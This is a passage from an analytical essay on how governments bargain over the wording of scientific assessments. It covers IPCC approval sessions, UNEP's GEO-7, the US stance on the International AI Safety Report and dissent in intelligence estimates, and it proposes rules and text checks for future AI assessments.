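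The objectors also said openly that the categories could hurt them in the treaty talks. Delegates on the other side insisted the chart was sound science and had nothing to do with politics, but according to Raman, some of them called the information the "weapon" they needed for the negotiations.

A contact group met over three days. Sweden proposed a footnote to address the developing countries' concerns, and the Netherlands proposed new wording that kept the income groups. The objectors rejected both. A precedent strengthened their position. Two weeks earlier, at a session in Yokohama, governments had replaced similar income categories with "developed" and "developing" in the summary on impacts.

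Unable to agree, governments deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs, by Hughes's count. Mach and colleagues count three figures and ten separate panels. The Netherlands and the authors then tried to keep at least a reference to the relevant parts of the underlying report, but the objectors had that removed too. The material stayed in the underlying report, though twelve developing countries recorded reservations about it there.

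This was probably drift, since the figures would likely have survived in some form if governments had not been about to negotiate a treaty. The objection to the method would have justified a clearer label or a different grouping, but it is harder to see how it justified deleting a pointer to the full analysis. Mach and colleagues also report that some of the lost figures and panels grouped countries by region, which several objectors had described as the usual and acceptable alternative. But the governments that defended the figures had a stake too, and if they had won, the summary would have contained a chart with a real weakness that suited them.

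The section on international cooperation also lost most of its text. Its lead author, Robert Stavins, wrote afterwards that governments would approve it only without any text that was "uncomfortable for any one individual government", which meant cutting almost 75% of it in about two hours. Mach and colleagues put the cut at 66%.

Other changes in Berlin were less drastic, and some probably improved the summary:

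| Subject | Draft | Approved text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel subsidies | Reducing them can cut emissions "at negative social cost" | Reducing subsidies "in various sectors" can cut emissions | Readers no longer learn that society can gain overall from the cuts |
| Private companies | They can play an important role in cutting emissions | They play central roles in causing emissions as well as in cutting them | Adds a relevant fact that the draft had left out |
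| Removing carbon dioxide from the air | Many scenarios relied on it | Its availability and scale are uncertain, and it carries risks | Makes a weakness in the scenarios easier to see |

Saudi Arabia led the objections on subsidies, Malaysia led those on private companies, and Bolivia led those on carbon removal. The first change also made the sentence broader and longer, so a reader who judged it by length might conclude that governments had added information.

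### What the authors made of it

In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three responses by people who had worked on the report. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi printed some of the deleted material and complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of review. Victor told Howard that diplomats and scientists should ideally be further apart, but governments would never agree to it. He advised readers to look to national assessments for politically difficult subjects.

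In *Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha thought such a separation would make the summary less relevant to policy. They argued that government approval is "precisely what makes the IPCC distinct from any number of technical reports". They wanted scientists and officials to talk more, and earlier, so that authors would understand a chart's political meaning before bringing it to a final session.

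Victor called this "overly optimistic". He said that almost none of the some 38,000 comments on the report's drafts gave any sign of the fight over country data. But the written comments that Hughes reproduces did show a clear split over how to compare countries, and the deletion in Yokohama was a further warning. Earlier talks might have produced a chart with several groupings that was harder to attack, or led the authors to drop the chart before anyone outside saw it.

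Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group behind the report, and his colleague Jan Minx took a third position. They compared scientists to mapmakers, who chart the possible routes to different climate goals, and policymakers to navigators, who choose among them. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer said the document still rested firmly on the science, and for that reason he rejected the charge that it had become a summary *by* policymakers. He thought the real difficulty was that facts and values are entangled, and he wanted future reports to set out different viewpoints openly.

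Edenhofer's defence is correct but limited. Nobody had shown that the approved text contradicted the underlying report. But a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead readers about which of the report's findings are most important, and checking it for consistency with the report will not reveal this.

The mapmaker comparison doesn't fully fit the Berlin dispute either. Governments there were arguing over a chart of past emissions, which is part of the map rather than a choice of route. Edenhofer and Minx were right that the choice of groups involved a judgement about what matters. The usual remedy is to show more than one grouping, which the authors could have done without any government's help.

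### Do governments stand by what they approve?

People who have run approval sessions usually defend them by arguing that a government that has agreed to a sentence will find it hard to dispute it later. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". Field called the process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, because scientists get to test their explanations on the people who will use them.

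Delegates in treaty talks generally expect one another not to question an approved IPCC summary, and campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court against governments. A ministry could much more easily dismiss a report that its own officials had not helped to write. De Pryck and Hulme, who criticize the process in other respects, regard approval as one of the main reasons for the IPCC's standing with policymakers.

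But a government can still distance itself from a summary it has approved. After approving the 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the climate talks two months later, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. None of the four got the text changed, so governments' ownership of the summary may have protected its wording even though it did not secure these countries' support.

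Officials who approve a text also don't speak for everyone who makes policy at home. Britain has long been one of the most active countries in these sessions, but *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* finds that British MPs underestimate how soon emissions need to peak, even though this is one of the IPCC's central messages.

Most of the case for ownership rests on testimony from participants. Nobody can rerun an assessment with the government approval step removed to see whether ministers take it less seriously. The claim is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown, so a commissioner who agrees to deletions in return for ownership accepts a known loss for an uncertain benefit.

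If nearly 200 governments, including oil exporters, approve a strong statement, that is good evidence that the statement was hard to refute. Readers can't conclude anything from a topic's absence from the summary, so they should look for it in the underlying report.

### What a comparison of drafts cannot show

All these studies start from a draft, so they miss any earlier softening by the authors. De Pryck and Hulme describe authors and chairs checking in advance whether a statement is defensible or crosses some government's "red line", which can lead to self-censorship. One IPCC lead author reports in *Defogging Climate Change Communication* that authors may avoid clear statements after critical comments.

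If a chapter's evidence supports "very likely" but the authors write "likely" in the draft summary to avoid a fight, delegates may approve the sentence without discussion. A researcher who compares the draft with the approved version will find no change and may count the sentence as a success. The session with the fewest disputes could therefore approve the summary that departs most from the evidence.

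Like governments, authors can pursue their own aims in a summary. One example is the carbon budget, the idea that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. *Changing climate change* traces how a group of scientists developed the idea in journals and then gradually moved it into the 2013 and 2014 summaries because they thought it would make the problem easier to act on politically. During approval, authors even produced completely new numbers to ease governments' concerns. The idea was well supported, so this was not necessarily drift.

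Mach and colleagues also did not check how well the final summaries represent the underlying reports. Gabriel Chan, who helped write the 2014 mitigation report, told Inside Climate News that this was an important missing piece. To check, someone would have to list each chapter's main findings and see which ones reached the summary and how strongly they are stated there. This would be slow but more informative than counting words.

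### What would carry over to AI

If governments also asked to approve the wording of AI assessments, the climate record would be a fair guide to only some of the results.

A veto would create much the same incentives. Authors would probably soften sentences in advance, and governments with large, expert delegations would have the most say. In AI those are often the governments whose companies build the models, so a developer might be able to influence the text without attending. There is a climate precedent for this too. At the 1995 session in Madrid, the Saudi delegation exchanged notes with the head of an industry lobby group.

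There is no global AI treaty with national targets, so governments lack the motive behind the worst fights at the IPCC. But comparisons between countries could still cause disputes, since developing countries already want the UN panel to address financing and technology transfer. Developed and developing countries would both see that a chart sorting countries by computing power could be used to argue about who owes what to whom.

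In an AI assessment, authors would have less evidence with which to defend their findings. The IPCC's last full assessment drew on about 66,000 peer-reviewed articles, so an author on the podium can usually point to a chapter and a body of research. Research on the most advanced AI models is much thinner, and a good deal of it comes from the companies that make them. A delegate who called a finding poorly supported would more often be right, so a delegate who simply disliked a finding could more plausibly make the same objection.

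The analysis deleted in Berlin remained in the long report and the technical summary, where anyone could read it. The UN panel's annual report is itself a summary, so if governments approved it line by line and deleted a finding, there might be no fuller document that still contained it.

The largest difference is how fast the evidence changes. IPCC authors spend weeks or months revising a summary between the government review and the final session, and the evidence on sea level barely changes in that time. A sentence about what AI systems can do may be out of date before delegates reach it, and the authors could not update it without getting everyone's agreement again. A government that disliked a finding could delay it for a few months and then object, truthfully, that it was old.

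Finally, consensus would give a veto to governments that did not want the assessment, such as the United States, which voted against appointing the UN panel's members. American approval of the summary would be very valuable because of that opposition, but the other governments would have to decide how many findings they were willing to give up to get it.

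## Publishing when the parties do not agree

A reluctant government's bargaining power depends largely on what happens if it refuses to agree, which game theorists call the disagreement point. When the parties to an assessment cannot agree, the organisers can delay the report, delete the disputed part, print the objection, publish the authors' text without endorsement, or publish no summary.

Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of some harm, while people who see no report would guess 5%. The authors want readers to believe 20%, and one government wants them to believe the lowest figure possible. With invented numbers for how far readers discount a contested finding, the options might compare like this:

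| If the talks fail, the organisers | What readers believe |
|---|---|
| Publish nothing, or delete the sentence | 5% |
| Delay the report by two years | 5% until then, 20% afterwards |
| Publish the authors' figure without endorsement | 16% |
| Publish the authors' figure with the government's objection beside it | 18% |
| Publish the authors' figure as the official finding | 20% |

The government has no reason to approve a higher figure than readers would believe if it refused. If nothing is published when the parties disagree, authors who need the government's approval have to lower their figure to about 5%. If the authors' text becomes the official finding anyway, the government gains nothing by refusing, so the authors can keep their figure. The same reasoning applies to a campaign group that wants a high figure and can block a low one.

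A government that threatens to block a whole report over one sentence may be bluffing if it wants the rest of the report, but it can delete that sentence without losing anything it wants. A rule that drops whatever delegates cannot agree on is therefore easier to exploit than one that blocks the whole report when they disagree. Governments exploited the rule of dropping disputed material in Berlin in 2014, when they deleted the IPCC's charts of emissions by income group.

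Delegates' expectations matter more than the formal rules. Under the IPCC's principles, if governments cannot reach consensus on a report, differing views should be explained and, on request, recorded. In practice, chairs usually keep looking for wording everyone will accept, so delegates behave as if they had a veto. But in Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegation gave way once the alternative was a footnote naming only Saudi Arabia.

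### When doing nothing suits one side

Delay favours whoever wanted the report later, even if it looks neutral. In October 2026, governments met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when to publish the IPCC's next main reports. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the most vocal in wanting the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come out after the 2028 global stocktake. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing in time for the stocktake required a decision by the end of 2026. He suspended the meeting without a decision, and the IPCC had not set a date to resume when Carbon Brief published its account on 20 October.

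Countries that want the later date don't have to persuade anyone, because each failed meeting brings them closer to getting it. They would have this advantage even if their concern for authors in developing countries were entirely sincere. The IPCC could have reversed it with a rule that the scientists' proposed dates apply unless governments agree on others.

### The Global Environment Outlook

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes its *Global Environment Outlook* roughly every five years. The seventh edition is the work of 287 experts from 82 countries, according to UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future*, and is more than 1,200 pages long. Governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, as they do at the IPCC.

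Country representatives met for five days in late October 2025 but could not agree on a key text of a UN environment report. UNEP said this had never happened before. The news agency AFP, which saw the minutes, reported in *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*, published by eNCA, that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries objected to wording on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies.

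*U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* (The Energy Mix, 2026) quotes Robert Watson, a co-chair of the report who had also directed the IAASTD farming assessment. He told the BBC that the United States did not attend the October meeting, then joined by teleconference at the end to declare that it could not agree with most of the report. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, also recalled that the Americans spoke only at the end, though she defended countries' right to dissent. Concessions on individual sentences would probably not have won over a government that rejected most of the report, so any that other delegations made for its sake were wasted.

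UNEP published the full report on 9 December anyway. It also issued an executive summary, *Global Environment Outlook 7* (2025), with a notice that its views are those of the authors. The objectors had prevented the approval of a summary, but they did not get a softer text. One of the key messages in the executive summary calls for phasing out and repurposing harmful subsidies worth about $1.5 trillion a year, a subject on which governments had clashed in October.

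Some of their objections may have been legitimate. Whether countries should phase out fossil fuels is partly a question of policy, and a government can accept every estimate of warming and still oppose a phase-out. The mandate called for an assessment of solutions as well as the state of the environment, which invited this argument. If the summary had kept findings separate from proposed measures, governments could have approved the findings while they argued over the measures. That might not have satisfied the United States, which by Watson's account also rejected the report's findings on climate change and biodiversity.

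Publishing without approval let the authors keep their findings, but the findings lost some of the official standing that approval would have given them. At the UN Environment Assembly in December, delegates could not agree on how to refer to the report and left it out of their decision on UNEP's strategy for the next four years, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). The ministers' declaration did welcome the report's launch.

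UNEP could also have been clearer about what had happened. Its online timeline lists the October session as a "Review and Approval Meeting" and then the December launch, without giving the outcome. A reader could easily assume that governments had approved the summary.

### Refusing to "welcome" a report

Governments can also bargain over how to receive a finished report, as they did with the IPCC's 1.5°C report at the Katowice climate talks in December 2018. The Maldives, speaking for small island states, proposed that the meeting "welcome" the report, but Saudi Arabia, the United States, Kuwait and Russia would only "note" it. The US State Department explained that welcoming the report would imply endorsing it.

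Because the meeting needed consensus, the four were able to block the stronger verb. The conference later agreed to welcome the report's "timely completion" rather than the report itself.

The IPCC had already published the text, so this was a much better place for a fight than the approval session. Delegates who have to show their governments a victory can win one over the choice of a verb, and anyone can still look up what the report says about coral reefs at 1.5°C. The small island states did lose something, since a unanimous welcome would have helped them press for larger emissions cuts.

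### The United States and the 2026 AI safety report

The *International AI Safety Report* has no approval session that a government could block, but a government can decline to be named in the report. The UK government published the first edition in January 2025, with a nominee from the US Department of Commerce on the advisory panel. In November 2025, an interim update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*) still described a panel from 30 countries. The February 2026 edition no longer lists the United States.

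Bengio confirmed at the time that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions of the report but declined to back the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a reporter asked why. The United States may have disliked a finding, or it may have been withdrawing from joint international work in general, since it had just left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization.

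Its public statements fit the second explanation better. Two weeks later, at the Delhi summit where the report was showcased, the head of the White House science office said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also argued that policies focused on "safety and speculative risks" protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He did not mention the report. The United States was still willing to join some common texts, since it endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration (Brookings, 2026).

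There is no public evidence that the refusal changed the text, and publication did not depend on any government's signature. But without the drafts and comments, outsiders cannot rule out that the writers softened a sentence after the earlier American feedback, perhaps in an unsuccessful attempt to win American support.

Readers also learned very little from the refusal. Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so even a signature would not have meant agreement with each finding. A missing signature is harder to interpret. If American officials thought that the chapter on cyberattacks overstated the evidence, two sentences explaining why would have been far more useful to readers in other countries than the refusal, and the report's procedures allowed for such a note.

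### How intelligence agencies record dissent

American intelligence agencies have decades of practice at issuing a joint judgement with the disagreements left in. A National Intelligence Estimate is their most authoritative assessment of a question, such as whether another country is building nuclear weapons. The National Intelligence Council, which works across the agencies, manages the process:

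1. A council officer writes terms of reference that set out the questions, and the agencies comment on them.
2. One or more analysts write a draft.
3. Representatives of the agencies go through the draft line by line. An agency that cannot accept a judgement may write a dissent, traditionally in a footnote.
4. A board of agency heads approves the estimate, with any dissents.

The line-by-line meeting resembles an IPCC approval session, except that an agency that continues to disagree gets a footnote, and the estimate still goes to the president with the majority's judgement.

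Intelligence agencies have interests too. In September 1961, most U.S. agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more missiles, dissented and estimated about 50. The Soviet Union actually had about four. Because the Air Force could record its number separately, the other agencies did not have to average it with theirs, which would have produced a figure in the thirties.

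The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons shows what a dissent can do and how readers can miss it. Senators had asked for the estimate as Congress prepared to vote on authorising war, and the agencies finished it in about three weeks. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade unless stopped. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) thought that Iraq was making at least a limited effort, but that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive programme.

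The agencies printed this dissent prominently. The key judgements, a short section at the front, opened with a paragraph that referred readers to INR's alternative view at the end of the section. INR also argued that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for artillery rockets, not for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, also doubted that the tubes were for enrichment but agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

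Another of INR's objections was much harder to find. INR called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but did so in a box about the tubes, roughly 60 pages from the passage on uranium. President Bush repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. A White House official later said that the president and his national security adviser had not read footnotes in a 90-page document.

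Few legislators read it either. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had gone beyond the summary, according to the people who guarded the copies. The unclassified version released to the public on 4 October 2002, a week before Congress voted to authorise force, left out INR's view of the nuclear programme as a whole. It mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but did not identify their agencies.

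American inspectors concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. INR had therefore been closer to the truth than the majority, though still too suspicious. But INR and the other agencies all wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so recording dissent could not have preserved a better answer on that question.

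Congress reorganised the agencies under a new Director of National Intelligence in 2004 and required the director to make sure that analysts tested alternative explanations. Common standards issued in 2007 required analysts to explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. In an estimate on Iran that November, the agencies said they now tried to explain the reasons for their disagreements and show those disagreements in the key judgements.

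One judgement in that estimate was that Iran could probably produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. The next sentence, in brackets, gave INR's view that this was unlikely before 2013 because of technical and management problems. The dissent took up one line, and anyone who read the finding would almost certainly have read the dissent too.

### Writing the fallback into the mandate

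The best time to agree on a fallback is before drafting begins, when governments and companies don't yet know which findings they will dislike. Once a draft exists, each of them can work out whom a proposed rule would help. A workable rule for an AI assessment would have four parts:

- The authors publish on a fixed date, whether or not everyone has agreed.
- If a party refuses to endorse the report, any wording the authors conceded only to win its support goes back to what they had before. Corrections based on evidence stay.
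- A party that rejects a finding may write up to 100 words stating which finding it rejects and why. The organisers print this directly beneath the finding, and repeat it or a one-line version wherever the finding appears, including in the summary and the press release.
- The opening page lists who endorsed the report and who declined.

The third part would improve on the UN AI panel's plan to print disagreements at the end of its report, but it needs limits. If 30 governments each wrote 100 words about one finding, readers would have to read 3,000 words of objections, so parties with the same objection should sign a joint note. The authors should be able to add a short reply, since a company could otherwise use its note to raise doubts that the evidence has already resolved.

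A party can still bargain by threatening to write a dissent note, but the threat fails if the authors would rather publish a clear finding with an objection under it than a vague finding with no objection.

This rule gives the authors a lot of power, so they should have to answer objections in writing before the text becomes final. Some governments will refuse to take part without a veto. An organiser who needs them can let them approve a separate political statement, negotiated after the report is published.

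## Checking a finished report for signs of bargaining

Most people who read an assessment did not see its authors and reviewers settle the wording, and they can learn little from the fact that everyone agreed. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models a group in which any member can block a proposal. In the model, the same record of agreement can come from open support, from reluctant members who stood aside, or from a proposer who had already lowered the demand. If the record shows only that the proposals passed, members may have stood aside on none of them or on all of them.

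Readers therefore need other documents, ideally an earlier draft, the underlying report and a record of who asked for what. The signs below are reasons to look further, but each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Most edits soften the risk | The draft overstated the evidence | Compare each edit with the underlying report |
| Hedges cluster on politically sensitive findings | The evidence for those findings is weaker | Compare sensitive and other findings that the underlying report rates as equally certain |
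| A vague term replaces a precise one | The precise term was wrong or too narrow | See whether the text defines the new term, and whether opponents would read it the same way |
| A figure vanishes | The authors needed space or moved it | Search the tables, footnotes and underlying report |
| Two unrelated passages change, each to suit a different party | Both changes were corrections | Look in the minutes for a party that linked them |
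| Positions match affiliations | Colleagues know the same evidence | See what these people say when their employer has no stake |
| Estimates converge without new evidence | Members had misread the question | Read their reasons for changing, and the first-round answers |
| The summary stresses different findings from the body | Officials need some findings more than others | List each chapter's main findings before reading the summary |

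Added hedges are weak evidence of bargaining on their own, because people often add them when they revise a text. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares medical notes drafted by AI with the versions clinicians finished. Among 62,811 replaced passages, the number containing a hedge rose from 5,088 to 6,756. Some clinicians may have wanted to protect themselves from blame, but they had nobody to bargain with. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), teams of AI agents wrote reports, and the hierarchical teams hedged about 53% more per 1,000 words than the flat ones. The study's measurements support repeated revision as the explanation.

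Where the hedges fall matters more than how many there are. Suppose an underlying report gives 20 findings its highest confidence rating, and ten of them embarrass a powerful government. If the summary hedges eight of those ten but only one of the other ten, weak evidence is probably not the reason.

Figures can also disappear without anyone objecting to them. In the experiment in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), people summarised texts that others had already summarised, and at every step their versions kept fewer key phrases than a control group's. A number in an assessment may likewise get lost between a chapter and the technical summary, or between the technical summary and the summary for policymakers.

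Checking whether bargaining made a term vague requires comparing more than two drafts. In 2022 Argentina, a major beef exporter, asked IPCC authors to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options", and Crippa and Bayer record no change in response. At the 2023 meeting, the draft synthesis summary referred only to "healthy diets", and Finland and Norway wanted the phrase to cover the environment as well. The final summary refers to "sustainable healthy diets". The last recorded change therefore made the term more specific, although the final wording looks softer than "plant-based diets".

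### Counting which way the edits go

A reader can look for signs of bargaining by counting the substantive edits between the draft and final summaries that weaken or strengthen the stated risk. In a hypothetical AI risk assessment with 20 such edits, 18 weaken the stated risk and two strengthen it.

If each of the 20 edits were equally likely to go either way, the probability of 18 or more weakening edits would be about 2 in 10,000. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns, and 211 of them have at least 18 weakening edits (190 have exactly 18, 20 have 19 and one has 20).

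This is good evidence that the edits were not like coin tosses, but it doesn't prove bargaining. Edits are rarely independent. If the authors decide to change "will" to "could" throughout a chapter, that one decision may produce six edits. Suppose the 18 weakening edits came from four decisions and the two strengthening edits from a fifth. If each decision were equally likely to go either way, at least four of the five would weaken the text 6 times in 32, or about 19% of the time.

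The draft may also have overstated the case, in which case honest editors would weaken it more often than not. The result depends heavily on how often they would do so:

| Share of edits that honest editing would weaken | Chance of 18 or more out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 21% |

The 60% row is plausible. In the passages that clinicians replaced, they removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381, so about 60% of the hedge changes were additions.

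The next step is to compare each edit with the underlying report. The reader can give a colleague both versions of each sentence, without saying which is the draft, and ask which one fits the report better. The results might look like this:

| Which version fits the underlying report better? | Weakening edits | Strengthening edits |
|---|---|---|
| The final version | 11 | 2 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 |
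| The draft | 4 | 0 |

Most of the imbalance arose because the draft overstated its case, but that doesn't explain four of the edits. The underlying report describes seven trials, six of which found that AI tools helped attackers work faster. The draft summary said that AI tools "usually speed up attacks", and one of the four edits changed this to "may affect the speed of attacks". The new sentence is true, so a reader who checks only for errors would miss the change.

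If all four edits concern products from one country, and that country's government asked for them, drift is the most likely explanation. If the edits are scattered across unrelated subjects and nobody asked for them, it is more likely that the authors were careless or tired. To call it bargaining, the reader would also need evidence that someone made a trade, threatened to block agreement or split the difference.

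The summary should be compared with the underlying report as it stood before the final meeting, because authors may later change the report to match the summary. At the IPCC's 2023 session, Saudi Arabia asked to cut a sentence from the long synthesis report, arguing that it had already been removed from the summary.

### A sentence on solar and wind power, March 2023

The IPCC's leaders long presented its approval sessions as free of political interference. De Pryck and Hulme quote John Houghton, a member of the IPCC's bureau, who wrote in 2007 that no changes were made to summaries "for political or ideological reasons". Readers can test this claim against the record of individual passages.

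Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023) covers the meeting in Interlaken, Switzerland, where governments approved the summary of the latest synthesis report. Paragraph A.4.2 deals with the cost of ways to cut emissions, and its history went like this:

1. Denmark, supported by three other countries, asked the authors to specify how far the costs of solar power, wind power and lithium-ion batteries had fallen. Saudi Arabia wanted to highlight carbon removal and other technologies that it called "unavoidable".
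2. A contact group discussed the paragraph on Saturday.
3. That evening, Denmark asked the full meeting to add that electricity from solar panels and wind was "now cheaper" than energy from fossil fuels in many regions. Norway and Germany supported the request.
4. Finland remarked that the use of fossil fuels was the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia strongly opposed Denmark's sentence.
5. The authors offered a different sentence. It stated that keeping high-emission systems going "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than a switch to cleaner ones.
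6. India, supported by Brazil, complained that the sentence ignored feasibility and challenges and so favoured developed countries. Finland and Denmark again pressed for the message about solar and wind. Governments then approved the paragraph with the authors' sentence.

The approved sentence doesn't mention fossil fuels or any alternative to them. A Danish minister could read it as support for wind farms, while a Saudi minister could take it to mean that old, inefficient plants are expensive to run.

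Denmark asked to *add* the sentence about cheaper electricity, so it was probably not in the text before the meeting that evening. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* quotes Axios reporters who wrote that this sentence "became" the vaguer one, which makes it look as if governments weakened a sentence already in the draft. Someone who compared the text from before the meeting with the final version would find a new sentence that was mildly unfavourable to fossil fuels, and would count it as a strengthening edit.

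The Bulletin covers only the full meeting, and reporters don't see the huddles, so nobody outside can tell whether the contact group cut Denmark's sentence from an earlier version.

The full synthesis report helps more. It states that electricity from solar and wind is now cheaper than electricity from fossil sources in many regions, so weak evidence was not a good reason to leave this out. Lack of space wasn't either, since the authors' sentence was two words longer than Denmark's. This was probably drift, because Denmark's sentence would likely have gone in with the same studies and no objection from an oil exporter. Denmark also had an interest, since it has a large wind turbine industry, but that doesn't make its sentence wrong.

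Some other passages in the summary became stronger. In a paragraph on energy systems, Denmark and its allies asked for wording on affordable renewables. Saudi Arabia and South Africa objected, but the authors agreed to the request, and governments approved text on the large contribution of solar and wind to cutting emissions. Elsewhere, governments replaced "strong" emissions cuts with "deep, rapid, and sustained" ones. Someone looking only for softened passages would miss these changes.

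### Linked demands and lost figures at the same meeting

The clearest sign of bargaining in Interlaken was that a delegate tied the wording on one subject to the wording on another. Germany wanted a paragraph on remaining emissions to explain how feasible carbon removal was. Saudi Arabia's delegate replied that if the authors added barriers to carbon removal there, her country would require similar language about solar and other renewables elsewhere. The authors left the barriers out because a later paragraph already covered them, so the threat may not have affected the outcome.

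Brazil obtained a sentence on biofuels in exchange for its agreement. It had asked the authors either to delete new sentences on electric vehicles or to add one on biofuels. The chair offered to record Brazil's comment in the minutes, but Brazil said this was not enough, and the authors added a sentence from an earlier approved summary. This bargaining over what to include gave biofuels more prominence without changing the findings on electric vehicles.

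A program that searches only a summary's paragraphs can report moved numbers as deleted. Tanzania, China, India and Saudi Arabia wanted figures on the emissions cuts needed to limit warming to 1.5°C moved out of the summary's main text. After two huddles, China proposed putting all the figures in a table directly below the paragraph, and the authors agreed.

A headline about fossil fuel infrastructure is harder to judge. At Saudi Arabia's request, the authors specified that the projected emissions assumed no "additional abatement". The clarification was fair because a power plant that later captures its carbon dioxide will emit less. The headline also lost a comparison with the carbon budget for 2°C. The authors said that keeping the comparison would require an additional statement. China, the world's largest coal user, opposed the deletion, so a country's energy industry is not a reliable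 guide to its position.

Hedges and odd wording sometimes had causes other than bargaining. Canada and France asked why the draft said that emissions "have been estimated to be" higher than in 1990, when an earlier report had said "were". An author explained that newer studies had increased the uncertainty. When China asked why "countries" had become "regions" in a passage on finance, an author replied that the authors were "as depleted as delegates" and could not remember, and they changed it back to "countries".

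### What text analysis can measure

Software can compare far more text than a person can trace by hand, though it is better at finding changes than at explaining them. In Bayer and Crippa (2025), *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, the authors compare the 2022 mitigation summary before and after governments sent written comments. It grew from 17,359 words to 22,212. They also use two measures of similarity, on both of which identical texts score 1:

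- Levenshtein similarity depends on how many small insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one text into the other. The two versions scored 0.51.
- Cosine similarity compares how often the texts use the same words, giving distinctive words more weight. Here they scored 0.75.

These scores show that the authors revised the summary heavily, but not whether they made it weaker or stronger. A correction can affect the scores in exactly the same way as a concession.

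The same study finds that governments comment most where they have most at stake. The government of a country with industrial output one standard deviation above average was about 40 percentage points more likely to comment on a passage about carbon capture. Bayer and Crippa stress that such comments need not be in bad faith. A country with many steelworks has a reason to protect them, but probably also knows more than most about how they could cut emissions.

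Crippa and Bayer had assistants compare 4,954 comments with the tracked changes to see which comments succeeded. On average, report authors incorporated 31% of comments, and 8% led to deletions. The assistants agreed with each other on 86% of the decisions about incorporation and 94% of those about deletion. But they counted any change that addressed a comment as incorporation. For example, when the United States asked why solar and onshore wind had similar capacity but different shares of electricity production, the authors added an explanation. The 31% therefore measures how responsive the authors were, and only some of those changes can have been political concessions.

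*DOCKET* (2026) traces wording from public comments into US government regulations. A language model classified 1,000 sets, each made up of a comment, a proposed provision and the final provision. In 13.8%, the final provision used phrasing from the comment that wasn't in the proposal. In another 15.8%, the agency addressed the concern in its own words, so a search for shared phrases would miss more than half of the comments that seem to have had an effect. A person who checked a sample without seeing the model's labels confirmed 80% of the supposed borrowings. Even a confirmed match shows only where the words probably came from, not why officials used them, and they may have copied them because they were clearer.

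The direction of change is harder to measure. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six IPCC assessments and from newspapers. They found that summaries for policymakers lean towards the more severe end of the ranges in the IPCC's technical summaries, while staying within those ranges. Newspapers lean further in the same direction.

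The shift in the summaries was fairly small. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke puts it at 4–13% of the maximum possible, depending on the assessment, or an average of about 0.08 to 0.26 points on a scale from −2 to +2. Scores from all three language models showed a shift in this direction, though one model gave lower scores than the others.

This is a good reason not to assume that government approval always softens a summary. But Galiani and colleagues compared technical summaries with final summaries, without the drafts in between, so we can't tell from their result which changes came from the authors and which from governments. Authors may have picked striking figures for the draft, and governments may then have removed some of them.

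The study doesn't really test the argument by Brysse and colleagues that climate scientists err on the side of least drama, although Pielke, a long-standing critic of the IPCC, thinks it refutes that argument. Brysse and colleagues compared predictions with what later happened, and a summary can be more severe than its technical source even if both turn out too mild.

### What outsiders can check in AI reports

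Much less of the drafting is public for AI than for climate, so outsiders can carry out only some of these checks:

| Document | What the public can see | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Successive editions and the names of reviewers, but not the comments or replies | Changes between editions, and the summary against the chapters |
| UN panel's preliminary report | The report, drafts of the panel's mandate and public briefings, but no drafts of the report | The summary against the chapters, and both against what members say in public |
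| EU code of practice | Three drafts, the final text and some participants' letters | Edits between drafts, and wording that matches a letter |
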